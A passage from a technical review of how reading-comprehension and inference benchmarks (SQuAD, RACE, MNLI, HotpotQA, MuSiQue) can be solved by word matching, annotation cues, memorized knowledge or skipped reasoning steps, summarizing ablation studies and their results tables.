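and returns the span with the highest total. The first term measures how well the span fits the expected type of answer. The second measures how many of the question's words, or words like them, stand within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. This network reached an F1 of 56.2% on SQuAD. The best single systems of the time scored about 78%, so the bare rule falls well short of them.

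A second network, FastQA, also read the passage in order. The researchers gave each passage word a yes/no mark for whether it occurred in the question, which raised an early version's F1 from 58.2% to 71.8%. The finished FastQA scored 77.1%, less than a point below the best competing single system on the leaderboard at the end of 2016, without the complex mechanisms other systems used to compare question and passage.

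Weissenborn and colleagues examined 50 of FastQA's right answers and judged that 44 fitted the rule. This is weak evidence about how FastQA worked, because a careful reader would have given the same answers. Its errors are better evidence. They examined 55, and 35 were what the rule would produce. For example, when asked which religion the Yuan discouraged to support Buddhism, FastQA answered "Tibetan", which is right next to "Buddhism" in the passage, instead of Taoism.

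### Easy and hard questions

Chen, Bolton and Manning had already found something similar in the CNN test. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, they built a classifier from eight kinds of feature, such as how often a name occurs in the article and whether the words beside it match those beside the blank. It got 67.9% of the answers right, more than any previous single neural network, and their own neural network got 73.6%. They then read 100 of the questions and found only two that required several sentences. Another 25 were either too ambiguous to answer with confidence or garbled by the software that replaced the names.

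Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, sorted the questions of 12 datasets into easy and hard. They called a question easy if a baseline network got any credit with the question cut to its first two words, or if the answer was in the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question. "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" is easy because the passage contains only one date. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions were hard. The network's F1 was 77.2% on all of SQuAD and 45.2% on the hard questions.

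Some of that drop comes from the method, since the hard set contains only questions that the same network had got wrong when it saw two words. On MCTest, with four options per question, the network got 4.3% of the hard questions right. A score that far below the 25% expected from guessing can result from selecting questions the network had already got wrong, but not from difficulty alone.

The researchers' hand labels don't have this problem. They labelled 30 questions from each set without knowing which set each came from. Among the SQuAD questions they considered valid, 59.1% of the easy ones needed only word matching, compared with 21.7% of the hard ones.

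### Twelve ways to damage a text

In their next study, *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) started with a capable system and altered the text it was given. They listed 12 skills that a reader might need and paired each with an *input ablation*, which removes or scrambles the feature of the text that the skill depends on. For example, they shuffled the sentences to test whether readers need to follow their order.

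Let x be a question with its passage, y the right answer, f a system, and σ the ablation for a skill s. The rule is:

if f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y, then a system can solve x without s.

If even one system, such as BERT, can answer a question after someone has shuffled the sentences, the question doesn't require the sentences to be in order, however other systems or people answer it.

The researchers used a large version of BERT and ten datasets. Five require selecting a span of text (SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0, CoQA, HotpotQA and DuoRC), and the other five are multiple choice (RACE, MCTest, ARC, SWAG and MultiRC). The researchers trained BERT on intact text and tested it on damaged text, except in the fourth ablation, where they damaged the training text too.

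| Skill | Ablation | SQuAD 1.1, F1 (%) | RACE, accuracy (%) | Average share of original score kept, ten datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Intact text) | None | 91.5 | 68.8 | 100 |
| 1. Reading the whole question | Keep only question words such as "who" and "how" | 15.2 | 56.7 | 53.2 |
| 2. Recognizing content words | Drop them from the passage | 17.4 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| 3. Recognizing function words | Drop words such as "the" and "of" from the passage | 80.7 | 62.0 | 89.2 |
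| 4. Knowing the vocabulary | Replace each word with its part of speech and a number | 61.2 | 26.1 | 47.4 |
| 5. Reading beyond the most similar sentence | Keep only the passage sentences most like the question | 68.5 | 52.1 | 69.6 |
| 6. Following word order | Shuffle all the words of the passage | 35.9 | 51.7 | 61.6 |
| 7. Putting a sentence together | Shuffle the words within each sentence | 62.1 | 59.7 | 78.5 |
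| 8. Relating sentences to each other | Shuffle the sentences | 90.3 | 66.8 | 95.4 |
| 9. Arithmetic | Replace numbers with random ones | 89.5 | 67.8 | 97.2 |
| 10. Logic | Drop words such as "not", "every" and "if" | 91.0 | 67.7 | 98.7 |
| 11. Resolving pronouns | Drop personal and possessive pronouns | 91.2 | 68.3 | 99.1 |
| 12. Following causes | Drop words such as "because" and "therefore" | 91.2 | 68.2 | 99.6 |

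Sugawara and colleagues conclude that most of the questions BERT could answer don't necessarily require grammar or complex reasoning. With only the content words, BERT kept 89.2% of its score on average. It kept 78.5% when the words within each sentence were shuffled, and 95.4% when the sentences were shuffled.

These averages make BERT look more robust than it was, because they aren't corrected for guessing. The effect is largest on SQuAD 2.0, where about half of the questions have no answer, so a system that always abstains scores about 50.1%. BERT scored 81.9% on intact text and 64.4% with the words shuffled within sentences. It kept 79% of its original score, but only 45% of the points above 50.1%. On RACE, the same correction lowers the share kept from 87% to 79%. On SQuAD 1.1, where chance is close to zero, BERT kept 68%.

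The shuffling was also less thorough than it sounds. In the span datasets, the researchers had to keep the answer in one piece, so they cut the text into chunks as long as the answer and shuffled the chunks. If the answer was four words long, each chunk kept four words in their original order.

### Answers without word meanings

The fourth ablation is the closest to a direct test of word matching. One SQuAD question is "To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France?" The researchers replaced every word with a code, using the same code wherever a word recurred in the passage or the question. The relevant part of the question became, in effect:

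NOUN7 NOUN8 … VERB4 in NUM0

and the relevant part of the passage became:

NOUN7 NOUN8 … VERB4 to NOUN27 NOUN28 NOUN29 in NUM0

BERT answered "NOUN27 NOUN28 NOUN29", which stands for Saint Bernadette Soubirous. The prepositions had codes too, but they are in English here to make the pattern easier to see. With a vocabulary of 248 codes and no words, BERT scored 61.2% on SQuAD.

Like the codes in the CNN test, these codes rule out the use of prior knowledge. Shuffling the words does not, since a system that has read about Lourdes might still pick out Bernadette's name.

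But the codes leave grammar intact. BERT could still detect that a noun followed a verb and a preposition, and using such patterns is part of knowing a language. The 61.2% therefore shows that a system can earn most of the credit on SQuAD without any information about what the words mean, though it may still need some linguistic knowledge.

Longer passages made matching much harder. HotpotQA normally surrounds the relevant paragraphs with irrelevant ones, and BERT's F1 with codes was only 16.8%. When the researchers removed the irrelevant paragraphs, F1 rose to 56.4%. With the original words, the same change raised F1 only from 63.6% to 76.3%. Adding irrelevant text that resembles the relevant text is therefore a fairly easy way to make a test less open to pattern matching.

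On RACE, replacing the words with codes lowered BERT's accuracy to 26.1%, about the same as guessing. The right option in a RACE question often paraphrases the passage, and once the words are codes, a paraphrase has nothing in common with the original. Many RACE questions surely require a reader to know what words mean, but this method can't establish that.

### What failures and successes prove

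If BERT answers a question correctly from intact text and wrongly from damaged text, this shows only that BERT, as it was trained, needed the missing feature; another system might not. Sugawara and colleagues demonstrated this by training BERT on damaged text as well, and found that many questions that had seemed to require word order did not. On SQuAD 1.1, BERT's F1 rose from 62.1% to 82.4% with words shuffled within sentences, and from 35.9% to 68.0% with the whole passage shuffled.

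On HotpotQA, BERT scored higher when trained and tested on sentences with shuffled words (66.8%) than on intact ones (63.6%). As on task 3 of bAbI, the system must have been making poor use of its full input.

Successes are more informative, but the rule applies to single questions, and a system can get a single multiple-choice question right by luck. The researchers averaged the shuffling results over five random shuffles, which makes the totals more stable but doesn't remove lucky guesses.

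They also applied the ablations one at a time. If a model can still answer a question without word order, and again without word meanings, the question may require neither. But each could also be a separate route to the answer, in which case the model would fail if both were removed. People use such redundancy too, for example when they follow a conversation in a noisy room. So the results don't show that SQuAD requires none of the 12 skills.

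The last four ablations barely lowered the scores, partly because they changed so little. An average SQuAD passage contains 1.4 words on the researchers' list of causal terms, and for a third of the questions the passage contains none. The list of logical terms doesn't include "unless", so the logic ablation would have kept the "unless" that the question about the tenant and the broken window depends on.

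The researchers took 20 questions each from SQuAD and RACE that BERT had answered correctly from the intact text, and judged whether a person could still find a good reason for the answer in the damaged version.

| Ablation | SQuAD: people (%) | SQuAD: BERT (%) | RACE: people (%) | RACE: BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 100 | 86.7 | 95 | 90 |
| Part-of-speech codes | 70 | 77.6 | 10 | 25 |
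| All words shuffled | 40 | 53.3 | 30 | 75 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 70 | 70.5 | 75 | 85 |

The largest gap, 45 points, is on RACE with all the words shuffled. One question was what we can learn about Chris Ulmer, a special education teacher. Given the shuffled words, BERT chose the right option, that he praises his students one by one. The researchers suspect that it used clues in the options that people don't notice. With only 20 questions per dataset, the exact percentages mean little, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

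### Systems that repair the text

A question may still require the missing information if a reader can work it out and put it back. Sugawara and colleagues considered this objection using a sample of SQuAD questions. For 55% of the questions, they could guess the missing function words near the evidence, but they never needed those words to answer. The objection therefore had little force for BERT in 2019.

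Newer models are much better at repairing scrambled text. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters of every word in recent news texts, so that "Jon Rahm won" became "oJn amRh wno". When asked to restore the sentences, GPT-4 removed 95% of the difference from the originals. When it answered questions about scrambled texts, it kept 87.8% of its performance, on a scale where 0 is its score on texts made of random letters. GPT-4 still recognized the scrambled words, so this result doesn't show that the questions can be answered without recognizing words.

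Word order may be harder to restore. According to *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), even powerful models often fail to recover the original order of scrambled Chinese expressions. But models can often succeed without it. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models extracted answers to competition mathematics problems from written reasoning. Shuffling the words of the reasoning preserved 62% to 90% of the answers, while replacing them with random words preserved at most 2.7%. However, extracting an answer from reasoning that leads up to it is an unusually easy reading task.

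A current model's correct answer on scrambled text shows that the question doesn't need word order only if the model can't restore the order. Researchers can check this by asking the model to reconstruct the text, as Cao and colleagues did, but a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the model recovered nothing useful.

### From questions to pairs of sentences

The most recent large study of damaged text mainly uses *natural language inference*, SNLI's task of judging how a hypothesis relates to a premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, note that researchers can reduce question answering to this task. The passage becomes the premise, and the question and a proposed answer together become the hypothesis. For example, "What did Jack shake?" and "his piggy bank" become "Jack shook his piggy bank", and the answer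 is right if the passage entails that sentence.

Findings about how systems compare two sentences may therefore apply to reading tests too. The flaws of a particular inference dataset don't transfer in the same way, because they come from how people wrote its hypotheses.

Those flaws are considerable. For SNLI and its successor MNLI, which covers more kinds of text, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI, where always choosing the most common label would get about 35%. Workers had fallen into habits:

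- *Contradictions* often contain "no", "nobody", "never" or "nothing". A premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks led to "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."
- *Neutral* hypotheses tend to add a purpose or a cause. The woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family.
- *Entailed* hypotheses are often vaguer than the premise, with "animal" for "dog" or "at least three" for an exact number.

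These cues are also common in other datasets. As *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports, Poliak and colleagues found that models shown only the hypotheses did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

ANLI, whose writers had to fool a strong model, has weaker cues. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI got 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% right in the dataset's three rounds from the hypotheses alone, compared with 71.3%, 43.3% and 43.0% from the premise and hypothesis together. So the first round still contained useful cues, and the later two were so hard that the premise barely helped.

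### Language models without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models, along with older models such as RoBERTa, on damaged versions of MNLI and ANLI. They shuffled the words, removed the premise, or removed all words of one class, such as nouns.

Damage can lower a model's accuracy in two ways. The model may lose the information it needs, or it may still have some of it but start giving the same answer to nearly everything. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52% on intact text. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the score s(a, x) that a model assigns to each possible answer a for an item x. They subtracted the answer's average score over all items, s̄(a), and took the answer with the largest difference:

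choose the a that maximizes s(a, x) − s̄(a).

An answer is then chosen only if the model favours it more than usual for that item. The correction doesn't use the right answers, so it can't leak them. It raises DeepSeek's retention (the share of above-chance performance the model keeps) from 22% to 49%.

| System | MNLI, intact (%) | MNLI, retention without nouns (%) | ANLI, intact (%) | ANLI, retention without nouns (%) |
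|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every system that answered directly kept a much larger share on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). The two OLMo models, which differ mainly in size, kept almost the same share on MNLI. The gap therefore seems to depend more on the datasets than on the models.

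Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. The paper says every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI, but this is slightly overstated, since the ratio is 1.6 for Mistral and 1.9 for Muse Glimmer. Grok's results also come from only 400 items per task, without the correction for answer bias. The exception still matters because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the other models without reasoning, and their main result may not hold for those models with reasoning switched on.

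### Memorized items or shortcuts

MNLI is old and widely copied, so a model may have seen its items in training and recognized them even without nouns. Alternatively, the remaining words may have given the answers away. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first looked for signs of memorization. They searched for the premises in an earlier version of OLMo's training data, which its developers publish. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's, the opposite of what memorization would produce. Models also didn't hold up consistently better on items whose premises were in that data. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and not all in the same direction.

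Better evidence comes from 368 new items, which no model could have memorized because Wikipedia editors wrote the premises after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. In 168 items, the hypotheses imitated MNLI's style. In another 148, the instructions ruled out MNLI's best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 paired old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences. If memorization explained the results on MNLI, retention should fall sharply on the items in MNLI's style. If cues explained them, retention should stay high on those items and be lower on the ones written without the best-known cues.

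| Words left in the text | Retention, MNLI style (%) | Retention, cue-free (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All except nouns (eight models) | 50–75, average 61 | 37–57, average 48 |
| Only nouns and verbs (seven models) | 42–59, average 50 | 62–74, average 69 |

Without nouns, the models retained about as much of their performance on the MNLI-style items as on MNLI itself, so memorization isn't needed to explain the retention. All eight models, including Grok, retained more on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. Among the MNLI-style items, the models also lost 11 to 28 points less on those whose label a simple classifier could predict from the hypothesis alone.

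A system that understood every sentence would also show the pattern in the second row of the table, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis treat as further support. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes "not" and "never", and the advantage of the MNLI-style items disappears. Without "not", the sentence about the bamboo seller means that she *is* taking money, which no longer contradicts the premise. A negation word appears in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones, so removing such words distorts the meaning of the MNLI-style group more.

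The first row also leaves a lot unexplained. The known cues add about 13 points of retention on average, but the models still kept 48% on items written to avoid them. Some cues probably remained, since the simple classifier labeled 41.9% of those items correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. The remaining words may also carry real information. If one sentence says that someone is sleeping and the other that someone is running, a reader can reasonably suspect a contradiction without knowing who they are. The results show that cues contribute to high retention on MNLI, but not that they account for most of it.

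### A benchmark answered from prior knowledge

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a third reason why answers can survive damage to the text when they studied BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. This part of their study is the closest to an ordinary reading test. They damaged the evidence for 1,519 yes/no questions but left the questions intact.

They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is yes than to a random one whose answer is no. A model with no information scores 0.5. They chose AUC because most of the models tended to answer yes when the evidence was poor, and a general tendency to answer yes does not affect AUC.

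| Model | BioASQ, retention with no evidence (%) | MNLI, retention with no premise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88 | 29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83 | 26 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 77 | 51 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64 | 41 |

This is most likely because the models already knew the biomedical facts. The wording of the questions doesn't explain it, since a classifier that saw only the questions got 64.5% right on recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9% from always giving the most common answer. The researchers also found no sign that the models had memorized the test items.

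BioASQ would thus pass a check for cues in the wording and still be a poor test of reading. It also shows why ablation results should be compared with a run without the passage. GPT-4o kept 92% of its above-chance performance with only nouns and verbs left in the evidence, but it kept 89% with no evidence at all. The first result is therefore almost no help in judging how the model reads, including whether it can read biomedical prose without grammar.

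### Whether such scores say anything about understanding

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that understanding is sufficient but not necessary for a high score on MNLI, so they conclude that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding". They regard understanding as a matter of degree.

This is right about a score taken alone, but their own experiment shows how a score can count as evidence when compared with a baseline. On the intact cue-free items, the eight models got 93% to 98% right, while the classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 41.9%. Cues in the hypotheses can't account for a gap of more than 50 points, so the models must have been using the premises.

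The gap doesn't show how the systems used the premises. A hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise is more likely to follow from it. Gururangan and colleagues report that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The cue-free items exclude the best-known cues within the hypothesis, but nobody has reported how a system that only counted shared words would score on them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis mention word overlap as a cue their classifier may have missed, and it is the cue that matters most to critics of SQuAD.

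They admit other weaknesses too. Most of the new items had a single annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are longer than the others, so they differ in more than their cues. The search of OLMo's training data would have missed paraphrased copies, and the commercial models' training data are unknown, so those models may have memorized parts of MNLI. A larger set of new items, with several annotators each and a word-overlap baseline, would provide better evidence than more tests on damaged versions of the old benchmarks.

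## Checking that multi-step questions need every step

Word matching works best when a single sentence contains both the answer and most of the question's words. Several research groups therefore built tests with *multi-hop* questions, whose answers depend on facts from two or more paragraphs. Word matching should help little if a system must find one fact before it knows which other fact to look for. But whether a question needs every step depends as much on the other paragraphs supplied with it as on the question itself, and many early multi-hop questions could be answered without the first step.

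### How HotpotQA works

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions from crowd workers for *HotpotQA*. They used Wikipedia's links to find pairs of related articles, showed a worker the opening paragraph of each, and asked for a question that needed both paragraphs to answer. One example is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader has to learn from one paragraph that the singer is Thom Yorke, and from the other when Yorke was born. Yorke is the *bridge entity* connecting the two paragraphs. Other questions ask for a comparison, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country.

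In the usual version of the test, a system gets the worker's two paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, which a search program chose because they were similar to the question. Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions by hand and estimated that about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs.

The workers never saw the distractors, so they couldn't check them for rival answers. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. One paragraph identifies the protected animal as the bonobo, and another gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* that only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal. A system can copy the former name from that paragraph without learning anything about the reserve.

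### Three studies from 2019

To find out how common this was, Min and colleagues built a version of BERT that read each paragraph separately and took its answer from the most promising one. It could not combine facts from two paragraphs, yet its F1 was 67.1%, compared with 69.8% for the best system on the leaderboard at the time.

People also did almost as well without one of the two needed paragraphs. Graduate students got an F1 of 87.4% on 200 bridge questions with all ten paragraphs, and a different group got 82.1% on the same questions with one needed paragraph removed.

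Min and colleagues then read 100 bridge questions along with their distractors. Only 27 required both steps. Of the rest, 35 had too few rival answers among the distractors, 26 could be answered from part of the question, 8 had only one step, and 4 were faulty. The share that didn't need both steps was far higher than the 6% Yang and colleagues reported, largely because Min and colleagues took the distractors into account. By contrast, the single-paragraph model did little better than chance on comparison questions that clearly needed facts about both things.

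In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) used a network that scored each sentence without seeing the others. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for picking at random. It succeeded on 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, another multi-hop test, and 88.0% in SQuAD. These figures somewhat overstate how many questions the network could answer, because finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer.

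One of their examples is a two-step question that ordinary word matching can solve. It asks which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. The text describes the Oberoi Group as "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", so a system can find the answer without learning how the family and the group are connected.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, added text instead of withholding it. One question asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted in 1992, and the answer is World's Best Goalkeeper. A system could find this by looking for anyone voted something in 1992, without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal added a copy of the relevant paragraph with a different name and a different honour, World's Best Defender. The original answer was still correct, but a system that didn't identify the father would now find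 two possible answers.

With such decoys, a standard network's exact-match score fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. Jiang and Bansal did not change the comparison questions, which made up 21% of the test, so the drop on the other questions was probably closer to 20 points. In 96% of the new errors, the network's answer overlapped with a decoy.

Training on questions with decoys brought the score back up to 37.7%. The network may have learned to connect the facts, or it may have learned to recognise decoys. Min and colleagues saw a similar recovery in a model that couldn't combine paragraphs. Its F1 fell from 67.1% to 46.8% on new distractors chosen to fool it, then rose to 60.1% after training on distractors of the same kind. A lower score on new distractors therefore doesn't prove that the questions now need both steps.

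### The test for disconnected reasoning

These studies showed that HotpotQA had shortcuts, but not how much of a particular system's score could come from them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, designed a test for this. ("DiRe" stands for disconnected reasoning.) Let C be all the text that the system gets and F the set of facts that support the answer. The test has four steps:

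1. Split F into two parts, F₁ and F₂, with at least one fact in each.
2. Run the system on C without F₂. Record its answer a₁ and its confidence s(a₁).
3. Run the system on C without F₁. Record its answer a₂ and its confidence s(a₂).
4. Keep the answer with the higher confidence. If it is correct, the system can answer the question by disconnected reasoning.

The system never sees all the supporting facts together, and nothing it finds in one run can affect the other.

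Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a question that asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. Sentence F₁ dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and sentence F₂ says India became independent in 1947. No other sentence mentions a country becoming independent.

Without F₂, the system can find the Cold War but no newly independent country, so suppose it makes a poor guess with a confidence of 0.1. Without F₁, it finds India and answers with a confidence of 0.8. The combined answer is India, which is correct, even though the system could never check that the two dates match.

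There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split n supporting facts into two groups, so three facts can be split in three ways and four facts in seven. A question counts against the system if any split produces the right answer. Questions with more supporting facts therefore give more chances for a lucky guess.

Trivedi and colleagues ran the test on XLNet, which had an F1 of 71.9% on HotpotQA. They attributed only 17.5 points of that score to connecting facts. A much simpler network got about as many points from connecting facts, so most of XLNet's advantage over it came from questions that XLNet could also answer by disconnected reasoning.

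The 17.5 points are probably a low estimate. When the Cold War sentence is missing, XLNet may answer "India" because it is the only candidate, but still compare the dates when it has both sentences. The models in Srikanth and Rudinger's study similarly used a premise that they could often do without. XLNet may also have learned in training that the Cold War started in 1947, and correctly connect that date to India. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test is unfair to such a system.

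### How MuSiQue tries to block shortcuts

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) explains why a system that can take a shortcut has little reason to learn every step. Suppose the system gets each step right with probability p, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r. It gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ, which is 0.66 for four steps when p is 0.9. If r is 0.7, the shortcut succeeds more often, and its advantage grows with the number of steps.

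To keep r low, they built multi-step questions out of single-step ones. They took the single-step questions from five datasets, including SQuAD, and looked for pairs in which the answer to one question appears in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

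A pair had to pass two checks with trained language models. The models had to fail to answer the opening question without the text. They also had to fail to answer the follow-up question when its link to the opening question was left blank, as in "Who succeeded ___?" If a model could still find the answer, Pohamba, perhaps because the text mentioned only one successor, the researchers dropped the pair. Only 26.5% of the follow-up questions remained.

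Crowd workers then turned chains of two to four steps into natural questions. Each question came with 20 paragraphs. The distractors answered other single-step questions, so they looked as relevant as the needed paragraphs. The researchers also made sure that the training and test questions shared no steps, answers or supporting paragraphs.

They compared the result with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose makers had combined facts by a small set of hand-written rules:

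| F1 (%) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

Models score far lower on MuSiQue when they use shortcuts, but they also score far lower when they have all the text. With all the text, the kind of model used for the disconnected reasoning test scored 47.3% on MuSiQue and 79.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Disconnected reasoning reached about 80% of the normal score on both. When the researchers repeated their filter on the finished test, 21% of the follow-up questions failed it.

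A stricter version, MuSiQue-Full, presents each question twice, once with all the needed facts and once with one missing. A system gets credit only if it recognises which version it can answer. The single-paragraph model's score falls from 35.7% to 2.3%, as expected, since it can't see the other paragraphs. The best ordinary model falls from 52.3% to 34.8%.

### Skipping a step or remembering it

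Modern language models can also skip a step by using prior knowledge. One question in MuSiQue is what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died. Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. If an evaluator removes the paragraph about Giles's death and a model still answers correctly, it may have used prior knowledge that he died in Belfast and followed the remaining steps, or it may have ignored Giles and picked the only currency in the text.

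A model that skips a step hasn't done the reasoning that the question was meant to test. If it instead fills in the step from memory, it has still reasoned through the whole chain, but it hasn't shown that it can read the missing paragraph.

Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, ran this experiment on MuSiQue. They removed the paragraph for the opening step and separately asked the model for the missing fact without any text. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, before and after the removal:

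| Version of the model | Knew the missing fact? | Two steps (%) | Three steps (%) | Four steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to reason first | No | 40.3 → 14.8 | 38.5 → 27.1 | 24.3 → 24.3 |
| Told to reason first | Yes | 40.2 → 30.0 | 30.8 → 39.7 | 20.7 → 23.9 |
| Trained on MuSiQue | No | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.7 → 54.4 | 56.2 → 57.2 |
| Trained on MuSiQue | Yes | 57.5 → 52.2 | 40.7 → 41.6 | 54.3 → 54.3 |

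On two-step questions, accuracy fell much less when the model had learned the missing fact, so it was probably filling in the step from memory. On longer questions, the version trained on MuSiQue lost almost no accuracy even when it hadn't learned the fact. It seems to have skipped the step, and may have picked this up from MuSiQue's training questions.

Removing a paragraph raised accuracy in several cases. The rise from 56.2% to 57.2% means little, because the percentages imply a gain of three questions out of 313. The rise from 30.8% to 39.7% is larger, at about 19 questions out of 214. Huang and colleagues take such gains as a sign that models fall back on prior knowledge even when told to use only the text. But removing a paragraph also shortens the text, which may itself help. Removing an irrelevant paragraph of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from shortening alone.

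### An audit of models from 2026

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, included that comparison. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, deleting the evidence for one step at a time. They summarise the results as a *behavioral necessity rate*:

BNR = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/|Hᵢ|) Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ)

N is the number of questions the model answers correctly with the full text. Hᵢ is the set of pieces of evidence needed for question i, and Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers correctly without piece h and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if a question needs three pieces, and removing each one in turn leaves the model's answer correct in two of the three cases, that question contributes 1/3. The rate would be near 100% for a benchmark whose questions need every step.

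| Benchmark | BNR (%) | Full text (%) | Irrelevant text deleted (%) | Needed evidence deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA with plausible false chains | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

Deleting irrelevant text made almost no difference, so the models weren't just reacting to a gap in the text. MuSiQue does better than the other two standard tests, but models still answered its questions correctly after nearly three-quarters of the deletions of needed text. This rate doesn't show whether a model remembered the fact, skipped the step, or found the same information in another paragraph.

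Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to block these routes. They replaced the people, places and works with invented ones and, for each step, added a complete path to a wrong answer. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is at West Museum. To find the son's manuscript, a system has to distinguish the son from the nephew.

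The rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. The higher figure should be read with caution, because deleting the sentence about the son leaves the nephew's path complete. Even a careless system will then probably answer "West Museum", and this counts as evidence that it needed the deleted sentence. The scores on the full text are a useful check, because a system that ignored family relationships would have to guess between the museums and would be right about half the time at best. The three models scored between 68.5% and 83.5%, so they were usually following the right path. About two-thirds of their wrong answers were the ones at the end of a false path.

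*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) made similar changes to MuSiQue one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact match was 59.1% with only the needed paragraphs. It fell to 50.9% when the paragraphs contained fictional facts, then to 47.7% when false chains were added too. (The paper's main results give the last figure as 44.3%.) The fictional facts lowered the score more than the false chains did, which suggests that memory had been helping the model. But *CRiT-QA* kept the real names in the questions, so the new facts could contradict what the model knew, which makes its wrong answers hard to interpret. Tao and colleagues avoided this by changing the names in the questions too.

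### How an evaluator can tell the difference

Together, these methods give an evaluator a way to find out what happened to a missing step:

1. Ask the whole question without any text. A model told Yun and colleagues who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF* without seeing a single paragraph. Such a question can't show whether that model reads.
2. Delete the evidence for one step, and in a separate run delete irrelevant text of the same length. If only the first deletion makes the model fail, it needed that evidence.
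3. If the model still succeeds, check whether the remaining text contains the missing fact somewhere else.
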